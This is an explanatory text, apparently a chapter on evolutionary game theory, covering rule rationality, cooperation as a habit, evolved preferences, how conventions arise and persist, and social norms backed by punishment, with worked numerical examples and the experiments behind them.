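People who learn by trial still treat every game separately, whereas Philippe Jehiel's 2005 model lets players group similar moves together. Suppose an opponent in a hundred-move centipede game passes at 49 of their 50 moves and stops at the last. A player who doesn't distinguish between those moves expects a 98 per cent chance of a pass at each one, and so keeps passing almost to the end.

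A player can lump whole games together in the same way. Eriksson and Lindgren simulated partners who face a new, randomly drawn table of payoffs between 0 and 1 in every round. No action always means "cooperate", so players choose among nine general behaviours, such as looking for a Nash equilibrium, minimising what the partner can get, or aiming for the largest joint payoff. Two players who always aim for the largest joint payoff average 0.71 each, compared with 0.5 when both choose at random, although in many rounds one player gives up a better payoff to reach the joint maximum. The rules that usually evolved aimed for the joint maximum and switched to punishment when the partner's move didn't fit that aim. Mistakes pushed evolution further towards cooperation. The simulation shows that a general rule can be profitable, but not that it saves effort, because these players still read every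 payoff table in full.

In 2008, the game theorist Robert Aumann distinguished *act-rational* people, who choose the best action in each situation, from *rule-rational* people, who follow the rule that does best on average over all the situations where they apply it. A rule-rational person can choose badly in a particular game even though their rule is the best on average.

His main example was the ultimatum game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing. Suppose proposers have 10 to divide, and offer 2 to people they think will accept it and 4 to people known to refuse low offers. The proposer knows the responder's reputation in nine bargains out of ten, and always offers 2 in the tenth, when the two are strangers.

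- Someone who accepts everything gets 2 on average.
- Someone who refuses low offers gets 4 in nine bargains and nothing in the tenth, an average of 3.6.
- Someone who checks each time whether the bargain is anonymous, and accepts low offers only then, gets 3.8, less the cost of checking.

If checking whether a bargain is anonymous lowers the payoff by more than 0.2 per bargain, refusing low offers everywhere is the best of the three strategies. An experimenter who sets up only the anonymous bargain sees a person give up 2 and gain nothing. If more than half of all bargains were anonymous, accepting every offer would beat refusing low ones, so the argument depends on how often people's ordinary bargains are anonymous.

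The economists Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter added another reason in 2016, which holds even if thinking takes no effort. In their model, players first choose which games to lump together, then see how the other player has lumped them, and then choose one action for each bundle. Lumping games together can commit a player to treating them the same way. If strangers could see that a responder treats all bargains alike, they would offer 4 as well, and the responder would average 4, more than the 3.8 earned by telling the games apart perfectly and without effort. This works only if others can recognise the habit, which is plausible in a village but much less so in an anonymous laboratory.

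Rule rationality may explain why people reject low offers, but the evidence also fits other explanations. In 2011 Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel made responders wait about ten minutes before answering. Without the delay people accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers, and with it they accepted 60 to 80 per cent. This fits the idea that people start from a rule and find the exception on reflection. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's account, slow learning from payoffs, has difficulty explaining the change because people gain no new experience while they wait. But the delay may also have let their anger cool. In the same year, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported that rejections almost disappeared in poor Indian villages when the sums were very large. People may think harder when more is at stake, or they may be willing to give up only so much money to reject an unfair offer.

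In 2003, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found evidence that people do not follow a rule blindly. They compared anonymous ultimatum games with games in which later proposers could see a responder's record. Most responders demanded more when their record was visible, so they could tell the two situations apart. Yet they still refused some offers that nobody else would hear about. To explain this by rule rationality, one has to claim that people correct for anonymity only partly. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than saying they cannot tell which game they are in.

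### Cooperation as a habit

David Rand and colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis to explain cooperation between strangers. Cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, because they meet again and reputations spread. They therefore acquire a habit of cooperating and bring it into one-shot games, where it doesn't benefit them. If they stop to think, they may notice that the situation is unusual and act more selfishly. The hypothesis predicts that thinking makes people cooperate less with strangers they will never meet again, but not when cooperating is in their own interest.

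Adam Bear and Rand turned this into an evolutionary model in 2016. Pairs of players meet in two kinds of Prisoner's Dilemma. In the one-shot kind, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. In the kind with future consequences, two cooperators get 3 each, and if either defects both get nothing. A player can act on habit, making the same choice in both kinds, or think, which lowers its payoff but lets it find out which kind it is in before choosing. The reduction from thinking varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one encounter to the next.

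Suppose 60 per cent of the games have future consequences, and players cooperate by habit. Thinking helps only in the other 40 per cent, where it lets a player defect and avoid the cost of cooperating, which is 1. Thinking is therefore worth 0.4 on average, and the best plan is to think whenever thinking costs less than that and to cooperate by habit otherwise. In a population that follows this plan, it earns 2.44 per game, compared with 2.36 for always cooperating without thought, 2.26 for always thinking and 0.96 for always defecting. Players who follow it cooperate in 60 per cent of one-shot games, although defecting would pay more in every one of them.

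Habitual defection is also stable, because a lone cooperator finds nobody to cooperate with. If habitual defectors and the thinking cooperators start in equal numbers, the cooperators earn more when over about 30 per cent of the games have future consequences. Bear and Rand found that selection never favoured people who defect by habit and cooperate only after thinking.

Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in 2017 that this last result depends on how the cost of thinking varies. Suppose only 20 per cent of games have future consequences, so that the best habit is to defect. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and other people think in a share q of their decisions, thinking is worth 0.6q, so people think in only 0.6q of their decisions. The share shrinks until nobody thinks. If thinking is instead free half the time and too costly the rest of the time, people think whenever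 it is free and cooperate when they find that the game has future consequences. Cooperating is then worthwhile because half of their partners do the same, so thought increases cooperation in this population.

### Fast and slow decisions

In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies that seemed to show the habit at work. In the main ones, four strangers each decided how much of a sum to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Contributors got back 50 cents for every dollar they put in. People who decided quickly gave more. Because generous people might just be quicker, the researchers also told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten. Those under time pressure gave more.

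Many participants ignored the time limits, and the 2012 analysis left them out. Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated one of the studies in 21 laboratories in 2017, with a plan that they had registered in advance. They analysed the results in both ways:

| Difference in contributions, time pressure minus delay | Original study | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |
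| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |

The points are percentage points of the sum each person could give. In the replications, 66 per cent of those under time pressure took too long, but only 7.5 per cent of the other group answered too soon. Leaving these people out undoes the random assignment, because it compares the quickest third of one group with nearly all of the other. If naturally quick people gave about 16 points more than everyone else whatever the instructions, the exclusions alone would produce a gap of 10.4 points. Including everyone avoids this problem and shows no effect, but it is a weak test of what haste does, because most people under time pressure missed the time limit.

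In 2018, Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer used a stricter procedure, in which most people kept to the time limits, and found more cooperation under time pressure. Rand reported in a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of 67 studies with 17,647 participants, that people cooperated 17.3 per cent more when experimenters encouraged intuition instead of thought. As the hypothesis predicts, he found no significant difference where cooperation could be in people's own interest.

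Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants in 2020 and found a much smaller effect of intuition on cooperation. Without the six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Those six are the least convincing test, because telling people to follow their feelings may suggest that they ought to be generous.

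Newer work has moved away from the simple claim that intuition is cooperative. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Valerio Capraro concluded that intuition favours self-protection, including avoiding harm and resisting unfavourable inequality. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues had 326 participants play a centipede game and answer a standard set of trick questions, which measure how readily people override a quick wrong answer. The scores did not predict how people played. The evidence up to 2026 therefore gives little support for the idea that hurrying people makes them noticeably kinder.

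Much of the underlying idea could still be right. The time-pressure studies assume that ten more seconds of thought are enough for people to notice that their usual rule doesn't fit, but someone who has cooperated profitably all their life may think for a minute and still not notice. In 2014 Rand and colleagues combined 15 of their own studies and found that previous experience with one-shot experiments partly explained why the effect of time pressure varied so much, which suggests that people learn new habits for the laboratory. But if the hypothesis is consistent with both quick and slow cooperation, it needs another test, such as whether people from places where strangers rarely meet twice bring less cooperative habits to the laboratory.

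### Decision rules in animals

Biologists had made a similar criticism of their own models. In 2013 Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau pointed out that most models of animal behaviour look for the best action in a given situation and assume that evolution has found some way to produce it, an assumption they called the "behavioural gambit". Genes influence how an animal learns and decides rather than specifying an action for every situation, and selection acts on how well this way of deciding works over the animal's whole life. An animal may therefore choose a poor action in a particular situation, especially one that its ancestors seldom met.

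In 2002 Alex Kacelnik and Barnaby Marsh trained starlings to get the same food after either a long or a short spell of flying, each marked by a different colour. When the birds could later choose freely between the colours, they preferred the one that had followed more work, even though the food was the same. A bird that has worked hard is hungrier, so food is worth more to it then. A rule that values a source of food by how much good the food did when the bird found it will usually serve the bird well, because a wild bird doesn't often find the same food at two very different levels of hunger and then choose between the sources at a third.

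For evolutionary game theory, the criticism means that learning rules, rather than actions, should compete. Hamblin and Giraldeau had already let several learning rules compete in 2009, in flocks where each bird can look for food or steal what others find. Stealing yields more food when few birds steal, so the best action depends on what the other birds do. The rule that lasted made a bird choose each action in proportion to the food that action had brought it so far, much like Roth and Erev's reinforcement rule for people.

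Fawcett and colleagues acknowledged that such work was still rare and mostly limited to foraging. This kind of explanation is also easy to overuse, because almost any odd behaviour can be attributed to a rule that did well in some past environment, and nobody can measure that environment now. The explanation is most convincing when it leads to a new prediction, for instance that an animal will stop making the mistake if the experimenter restores the conditions in which the rule works.

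### Keeping the players rational

Another group of theorists still assumes that people calculate, but lets their preferences evolve. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992. Players choose perfectly given their tastes, which may include fairness or revenge. Tastes spread according to the material success they bring, such as money or offspring. A person who enjoys revenge may do better than one who cares only about money, even though revenge costs money.

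In a simple ultimatum game, a proposer can offer an equal split of 5 each or keep 8 and offer 2. A vengeful responder refuses 2, and a selfish one accepts it. If proposers can see which type they face, vengeful people always get 5 and selfish people always get 2, so vengeful preferences spread. If they can't, they go by the share of vengeful people in the population. When this share is below three-eighths, they offer 2, selfish responders get 2 and vengeful ones get nothing, so vengeance declines. When it is above three-eighths, everyone gets an offer of 5 and the two types do equally well. Chance can then reduce the vengeful share until low offers are worthwhile again, just as chance can change the share of unconditional cooperators among Tit for Tat players.

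The approach seemed to work only if people could see each other's preferences, which is a strong assumption because selfish people gain by pretending to be vengeful. In 2001 Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, showed that if nobody can see others' preferences and people meet at random, selection leads back to people who behave as if they cared only about their own material payoff.

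Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull dropped the assumption of random meetings in 2013. If people with similar preferences meet more often than by chance, as relatives and neighbours do, a different type is stable even when preferences are invisible. They called it *homo moralis*. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from doing x when the other person does y. Someone of this type maximises

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

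The first part is the person's own payoff. The second is what they would get if the other person acted the same way, a version of the question "what if everyone did that?" The weight κ settles at the degree to which like meets like.

With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, such a person facing a cooperator values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5 − 4κ, so they cooperate if κ is at least 1/2. Facing a defector, they value cooperating at 3κ and defecting at 1, so they cooperate if κ is at least 1/3. Someone with a κ of 1/2, the value for siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, is therefore willing to cooperate whatever the other player does. Someone with a κ of 0 is the selfish maximiser of ordinary economics.

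This theory has an advantage over heuristics because it gives an exact prediction for any game from the payoffs and one number, whereas rule rationality predicts nothing until somebody specifies which games people treat as alike. It also has some laboratory support. In 2024, Boris van Leeuwen and Alger estimated preferences from people's choices in several social dilemmas and found that most people combined a moral concern of this kind with feelings about the other person's payoff. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed experiments on the centipede game and judged concern for others to be the most powerful explanation of why people pass.

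Players in this approach must still solve the game. In Alger and Weibull's model they also choose as if they knew how common each type of player is and how each type behaves, which demands at least as much of them as classical theory does. A taste for fairness may work as a heuristic, since a person angered by a low offer can refuse it without working out whether refusing will benefit them.

The 2026 centipede experiment suggests that neither approach is enough by itself. If nobody stopped in its six-move game, both players got nothing in one version and split the final sum equally in the other. Games were 24 percentage points more likely to run to the end in the equal-split version, although backward induction predicts stopping at once in both. Saponara and colleagues explained the results with a model in which rough rules for when to stop spread by imitation, and players put some weight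 on their partner's payoff. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 when the game ended in nothing and 0.4 when it ended in an equal split, but a fixed preference should not change with the final payoff.

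## How conventions arise and persist

Some rules are useful only because other people follow them. Driving on the right is safe in France and dangerous in Britain. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such rules in his 1969 book *Convention*, building on David Hume and on game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. A regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention if five things are true and the population has common knowledge of them:

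1. Everyone behaves in this way.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to do so.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. If all but one person behave in this way, everyone wants the last one to do so too.
5. The population could have settled on another, incompatible way of behaving, and everyone would then want the last person to follow that one.

Habits don't depend on other people in the way conventions do. Someone who drinks coffee every morning can continue after all the neighbours have changed to tea. An enforced norm does depend on others, but through their disapproval. A dinner guest may write a thank-you letter only to avoid seeming rude, whereas a driver keeps to the same side of the road as everyone else to avoid a collision, even if nobody would complain. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since people resent those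 who upset their expectations. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this may happen but need not.

### Owners and intruders

Biologists found that animals could have something similar without knowing what others expect. Two animals often differ in some way that both can see, such as which arrived first. Maynard Smith asked in 1974 whether such a difference could settle a contest even if it had no effect on who would win a fight. He applied the rule "persist if you came first, give up at once if you came second" to the war of attrition, in which the animal that persists longer wins. When all the animals use this rule, each wins half its contests and wastes no time, so it averages half the value of the prize. An animal that ignores the rule does worse, because it sometimes holds out at length against a first arrival that will not leave.

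Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, extended the result to Hawk–Dove. Suppose the resource is worth 4, an injury loses 10, and everyone plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Each animal is the owner half the time, getting 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 2. A mutant that always plays Hawk gets 4 as owner but −3 as intruder, an average of 0.5. One that always plays Dove averages 1. Neither mutant can invade, and the population does better than the 1.2 it would average if animals ignored ownership.

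The reverse rule, under which owners retreat and intruders take over, is equally stable, because swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" leaves the calculation unchanged. Maynard Smith and Parker called a rule "paradoxical" if it favours the animal with less to gain or less ability to fight. They found that such a rule can be stable, but that a population of animals that ignore differences in what they stand to gain would evolve towards the "common-sense" rule. They also doubted that any real difference between contestants is completely irrelevant. They claimed only that animals can settle contests by a difference even if it doesn't matter in a fight.

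Biologists still dispute whether animals follow an arbitrary ownership rule. In 1978 Nicholas Davies reported that in speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight, the resident always won. Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund repeated the work in 2004 with tighter controls and found that the more aggressive males tended to accumulate as residents. This suggests that residents win because they are more aggressive, rather than because they are residents. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, noted that most biologists had come to favour this kind of explanation. They knew of only two species, a social spider and a captive fish, with the reverse rule, in which owners give way to intruders. This scarcity counts against a theory in which the two rules are equally stable.

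Kokko and colleagues let the payoffs depend on how everyone behaves. If intruders fight often, many of them die, so those that wait for an empty territory have fewer rivals, which makes waiting more attractive. But an owner has more reason to defend its territory when few animals are left to challenge it. Kokko and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with randomly chosen death rates and risks, each starting from a state in which everyone always fights. In 592 of them, owners came to defend their territories while intruders always or sometimes retreated. In 398, everyone went on fighting, and in only 10 did the reverse rule evolve. These numbers depend on the ranges from which the death rates were drawn, so they don't estimate how many species respect ownership. The simulations do show that the common-sense rule can be much more likely to evolve than its reverse, even when owners are not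 better fighters.

Field studies may also miss the rule where it works best, because an intruder that leaves at once produces no fight to record. In one study of cichlid fish, intruders retreated without fighting in 95 per cent of encounters, and the researcher left those encounters out of the analysis.

Robert Sugden applied the idea to people in his 1986 book on the origins of rights. If two people want the same thing, the rule "whoever already has it keeps it" saves them a fight, and they can see who has it without a government or a contract. Sugden thought possession an especially likely basis for such rules because it is so easy to notice. The rule is not a convention by Lewis's definition, because someone who respects other people's possessions would still prefer them to give way in every dispute, even over things they already have. Hunting hare in the stag hunt isn't one either, because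 a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does and so doesn't care what the other does.

Economists therefore tend to use a looser definition. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Respect for possession and hunting hare both qualify, since each person does best to follow them if the others do.

### Learning from a few past plays

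A definition leaves open how a population comes to have one convention rather than another. Lewis's people have common knowledge of theirs. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a population can arrive at one with no common knowledge and very little rationality. A simple version for the stag hunt works as follows:

1. In each round, chance picks two members of a large population to hunt together.
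2. Each of them learns what hunters did on ten occasions, drawn at random from a record of, say, the last 30 choices.
3. Each assumes that the partner will behave like the hunters in the sample, and chooses whatever pays more on that assumption.
4. Occasionally a hunter makes a mistake, or experiments, and does the opposite.

If hunters make no mistakes and the record shows only stag, they will hunt stag for ever, because every sample contains ten stags. The same is true of hare. A mixed record eventually becomes uniform if each sample covers a small enough part of it, because a run of hunters will at some point draw samples that all favour the same choice.

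Mistakes make it possible for a population to leave a convention. Hunting stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag, and hunting hare always yields 3. Suppose two hunters in a stag-hunting population go after hare by mistake. A hunter whose sample of ten past choices includes both mistakes expects 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 from stag and still hunts it, and the mistakes eventually drop out of the record. If the sample includes three mistakes, the expected yield from stag falls to 2.8, so the hunter chooses hare on purpose and adds a fourth hare to the record. If enough of the next hunters draw similar samples, the record comes to contain only hare without any further mistakes.

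Returning from hare to stag takes more mistakes. In a population of hare hunters, a sample with seven stags still makes stag worth only 2.8, so it takes eight mistakes before anyone hunts stag on purpose. If hunters err once in a hundred choices, the chance that three given choices are all mistakes is one in a million, and for eight it is one in ten million billion. The population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag, and that share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. Young calls such a state stochastically stable.

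The result depends on the payoffs. If a hare were worth 1.5, it would take four mistakes to upset the hare convention and seven to upset the stag convention, so stag would be stochastically stable. In symmetric games with two actions, the process selects the risk-dominant action, the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Here that action is hunting hare whenever a hare is worth more than 2. If two conventions are equally good, like driving on the left and driving on the right, neither has this advantage and the population spends long periods in each.

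Later work has tested how much the simple assumptions matter. Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, let players differ in how far they reason about one another. This changed behaviour greatly in the short run but not in the long run, when players adopted risk-dominant play if the game had it. Differences in how much people observe can matter more. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), players respond to samples, as in Young's model. A population cannot settle into a mixture of conventions if all players draw samples of the same size, but it often can if the sizes differ. In some games, most pairs who meet then fail to coordinate.

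### How long is the long run?

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar model in the same year. *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002) treats the two models together because in both, people choose best responses to the play they observe, and infrequent mistakes disturb the result. But in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, people respond to what the whole population is doing now, so the mistakes that upset a convention must all happen at once. Suppose that 100 hunters each hunt with all the others. If they all hunt stag, 25 of them must err in the same round before stag becomes the worse choice for the rest. Upsetting the hare convention takes 75 simultaneous mistakes, so hare is again stochastically stable.

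However, if each hunter errs once in a hundred rounds, 25 of them will err together only about once in a billion billion billion rounds. In practice, a population that starts out hunting stag will keep hunting stag. The long-run prediction is true, but it is no guide to the population's behavior, which depends on its history.

Glenn Ellison answered this objection in 1993 by pointing out that people mostly deal with their neighbours. Imagine the same 100 hunters in a circle, each hunting only with the person on either side. About once in a hundred rounds, two adjacent hunters will both go after hare. Each then has one neighbour who hunts hare, so stag would average only 2, and both stay with hare. The next hunter on each side now also has a neighbour who hunts hare, and switches too. The group grows by two every round and fills the circle after 49 rounds. A group of stag hunters among hare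 hunters shrinks from both ends, because the hunter at each end has only one neighbour who hunts stag.

Neighbours thus make the prediction relevant, but they also speed up the loss of the better convention. However, in some models with several towns, hunters move from a town where people hunt hare to one where they hunt stag, and the better convention prevails.

### What counts as a mistake

The selection of hare also depends on mistakes being equally likely everywhere. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if error rates can vary freely between states, a theorist can make any convention stochastically stable. Suppose hare hunters err once in a hundred choices, while stag hunters, who are doing well and take care, err once in a million. Three mistakes by stag hunters are then less likely than eight by hare hunters, so stag becomes the stochastically stable convention.

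So it matters how people err. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax studied this in 2016 with a laboratory experiment in which people in networks earned more by coordinating with their neighbours. Ninety-six per cent of decisions were best responses to what the neighbours had just done. People deviated less often when deviating would lose them more, and some deviated more than others. Their deviations also varied with the payoffs they had been getting, in a way that resembled trial and error.

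In the stag hunt, errors that become less likely as the loss grows favour hare even more. Someone who hunts hare by mistake among stag hunters loses 1, and someone who hunts stag by mistake among hare hunters loses 3. Under the logit rule with a noise level of 0.5, the first mistake happens 12 per cent of the time and the second about 0.25 per cent. In games with more than two actions, such errors can select a different convention from errors that are equally likely whatever the loss.

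### Half the crop

Field evidence for conventions is hard to interpret, because people in one place may behave alike only because they face the same conditions. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) uses unusually good data from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms, with 935 contracts under which a tenant farmer gives the landowner a fixed share of the harvest. The survey also included an index of each farm's soil quality, based on the yields of different soil types on test plots.

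| Tenant's share of the crop | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| Three-fifths or two-thirds | about 4% | 84.5% |

The soil is poorer in the south on average, so it makes sense that tenants there got a larger share of the crop. But within a single county the best farms were often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and a competitive market should give tenants on better land a smaller share. In the north nearly everyone split the crop in half whatever the soil. Southern tenants usually got more than northern tenants on soil of the same quality.

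Young and Burke considered the obvious explanations for why shares differed between north and south on similar soil. Average wages were lower in the south, so better-paid work outside farming does not seem to explain the difference. Other terms of the contract varied too little to make up for it. Output per acre rose no faster with soil quality than the test plots predicted, which is evidence against better tenants having taken the better land. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck later argued that uniform shares may be efficient because they give tenants suitable incentives over several inputs at once, but this would not explain the difference between north and south.

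In Young and Burke's model, a landlord is more likely to offer a contract the more it earns and the more neighbours use it. They illustrate it with an imaginary state where an acre yields $85 on high-quality soil, $70 on medium and $60 on low, and tenants refuse anything under $32. Without a pull towards conformity, tenants get 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the crop respectively. With a strong pull, the north, which has high and medium soil, settles on 50 per cent, and the south, which has medium and low soil, settles on 60. A single custom for the whole state would have to give tenants at least 60 per cent to keep those on the poorest land. Northern landlords would then earn $7 or $8.50 less per acre, and only farms along the border would gain from having the same custom on both sides.

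The pattern matches Illinois closely. But the survey recorded each farm's county, not its exact location, so Young and Burke could not test whether landlords copied their neighbours.

### Conventions in the laboratory

Experimenters can observe a convention from the start. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people over the internet and put them in groups of 24, 48 or 96. In each round, two people saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name. If the names matched, each won 50 cents, and if not, each lost 25. They saw only their partner's answer before being paired with someone else. Nobody knew how large the group was or had any reason to want the whole group to agree. In every trial, people proposed more names than there were players.

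When anyone could meet anyone, pairs rarely matched at first, but more than 60 per cent of the group used the same name by round 12, and everyone used it by round 22. The group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24. When people met only four fixed neighbours, pairs matched sooner but never more than 75 per cent of the time. Several names remained in use, and on average a third of the group used the most popular one.

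This looks like the opposite of Ellison's result, in which neighbours speed up the spread of a convention, but the payoffs differ. Hare spreads around the circle because a hunter with one neighbour in each convention does better by hunting hare. Every name gives the same payoff, so a person between two groups has no reason to prefer either name, and the border stays where it is.

An experiment by Edoardo Gallo, which Young (2015) describes in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, came closer to testing stochastic stability. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. Both sides named a demand, and both got nothing if the demands totalled more than 17. Before each bargain, the buyer saw a sample of the seller's recent demands on that buyer's neighbours in a network. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers came to demand the same amount, which varied across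 those trials from 9 to 14 units.

The theory predicts that the less information a group's least informed member has, the worse the group does, because a couple of unusually high demands from the other side are enough to lower that member's expectations. Gallo compared a network in which every buyer had four neighbours with a star network, in which five of the six buyers had only one. As predicted, buyers in the first network demanded about 10 per cent more.

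In the most recent human study, *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) tested how much people need to know to form a convention. They gave 40 pairs of students a task that researchers had designed for baboons. Both students in a pair saw the same two coloured squares, out of seven possible colours, and each picked one. The pair scored if their choices matched. The best solution is a shared ranking of the colours, such as blue before pink before yellow. The baboons had arrived at a shared ranking across their whole group, though they only played in changing pairs.

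Mohan and Biro told half of their 40 pairs that matching was the aim and the other half only that the score depended on both choices. Nineteen pairs formed a shared ranking within 294 trials, 9 from one half and 10 from the other. But the pairs who knew the aim took longer, 151 trials on average compared with 70. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. The result does not support the idea that people must understand a coordination problem before they can solve it.

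Mohan and Biro later paired 21 of the successful students with newcomers. These pairs formed a ranking faster, but not the one the experienced student had used before. Students brought the idea of a ranking with them and worked out a new one with each partner. Because these pairs stayed together throughout, the study can't show how a convention outlasts the people who began it.

### Overturning a convention

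The mistakes in Young's model are accidental, but people also change conventions deliberately. Damon Centola and colleagues studied this in 2018 with the naming game. Ten groups of 20 to 30 people first agreed on a name. Then members working for the experimenters, who made up between 15 and 35 per cent of each group, began to use a different name and never gave way. Minorities of 25 per cent or more won over most of the others, while smaller ones failed.

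A committed quarter of a group can replace an established name with an equally good one because people see only a sample of others' choices. Suppose ordinary members follow the majority in ten recent choices and toss a coin if these are evenly split. When a quarter of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, chance leads about 5 per cent of ordinary members to switch. This makes the new name more common in later samples, while the committed members never switch to the old one. In a large population, the old name survives only if the committed minority is smaller than about 22 per cent. With samples of three the threshold is about 11 per cent, and it approaches half as samples grow. The 25 per cent found in the experiment is therefore not universal, and Centola and colleagues expected it to vary with the setting.

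Outside the laboratory, people often change a convention by agreeing to move together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, after extensive planning. For centuries Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which crippled them, because families with sons expected it of a bride. Imperial bans had no effect. The practice ended within about a generation, which the political scientist Gerry Mackie attributed to societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that joined could stop without ruining its daughter's chances of marriage.

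## Social norms backed by punishment and reputation

A driver in France gains nothing by moving to the left while everyone else keeps right, but people could gain by breaking many other rules. Suppose the people who fish a lake all keep their catches small so that the stock lasts. Anyone who takes extra fish benefits, and benefits most when everyone else holds back. Something other than the wish to do as others do must keep such a rule in place.

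The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls rules of this kind social norms, and in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) she defines them by what their followers expect. Her definition applies to situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to the situation and prefer to follow it as long as they believe two things:

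1. Enough other people follow it.
2. Enough other people think that they ought to follow it. Some people need no more than this, while others also need to believe that a breach might bring punishment, or that compliance might bring a reward.

Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. A shopkeeper who would start cheating if all the others did is following a norm, while one who would stay honest regardless is following a moral rule of her own.

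Social norms can lead people to risk their lives. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) gives the example of Alexander Hamilton, who wrote down five reasons for refusing Aaron Burr's challenge to a duel in 1804, including the law, his wife and children, and his debts. He accepted anyway because he thought defying public opinion would end his usefulness in politics, and he was killed.

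A norm can exist even if nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whose norms obliged them to share food and return favours. They hunted alone and mended their roofs at night, so that nobody could ask for a share or offer help that they would have to repay.

A norm of cooperation can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual payoffs, a player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 by cooperating against a defector. Suppose that breaking the norm against someone who keeps it bothers a player as much as losing 4.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth only 0.5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because nobody minds breaking a norm that the partner also breaks.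 A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 0.5p + (1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above about 29 per cent. Norms can therefore collapse quickly once people stop expecting others to follow them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 2009 experiment in which Bicchieri and Erte Xiao varied these expectations. Each participant divided money with another person, who had no say. Some learned what earlier participants had done, some learned what earlier participants had said people ought to do, and others learned both. Each kind of information changed how much people gave. When the two conflicted, only what others had done affected how much people gave.

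### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod, who had run the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, asked how a norm could arise among people who simply copy whatever works. He defined norms by behaviour alone, so that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. In his norms game, 20 players each have four chances per generation to defect, for instance by cheating in an exam. Each chance has a known probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given player will see the defection.

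A defector gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Any player who sees the defection may punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. A strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness, each a multiple of one-seventh from 0 to 1. A player defects if the chance of being seen is below their boldness, and punishes a defection they have seen with a probability equal to their vengefulness.

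Axelrod follows one player, Lee, whose boldness is 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7. Lee defected once and gained 3 points, but another player saw him and punished him, so he lost 9. He lost 36 more because the others defected 36 times, and another 18 by punishing nine of those defections. His final score was −60.

After each generation, players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of their strategy, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. A little more than one strategy per generation changes at random. Axelrod thought of this process mainly as people imitating others who do better.

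Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. One run ended with almost no boldness and moderate vengefulness, partway to a norm. Two ended with little of either, and two with great boldness and almost no vengefulness. He found that these were stages of a single process. At first vengefulness averages about one-half, so bold players lose many points and boldness falls steeply. Vengefulness then declines too, because a punisher loses 2 points each time and gains nothing. When hardly anyone punishes, boldness returns and the norm disappears.

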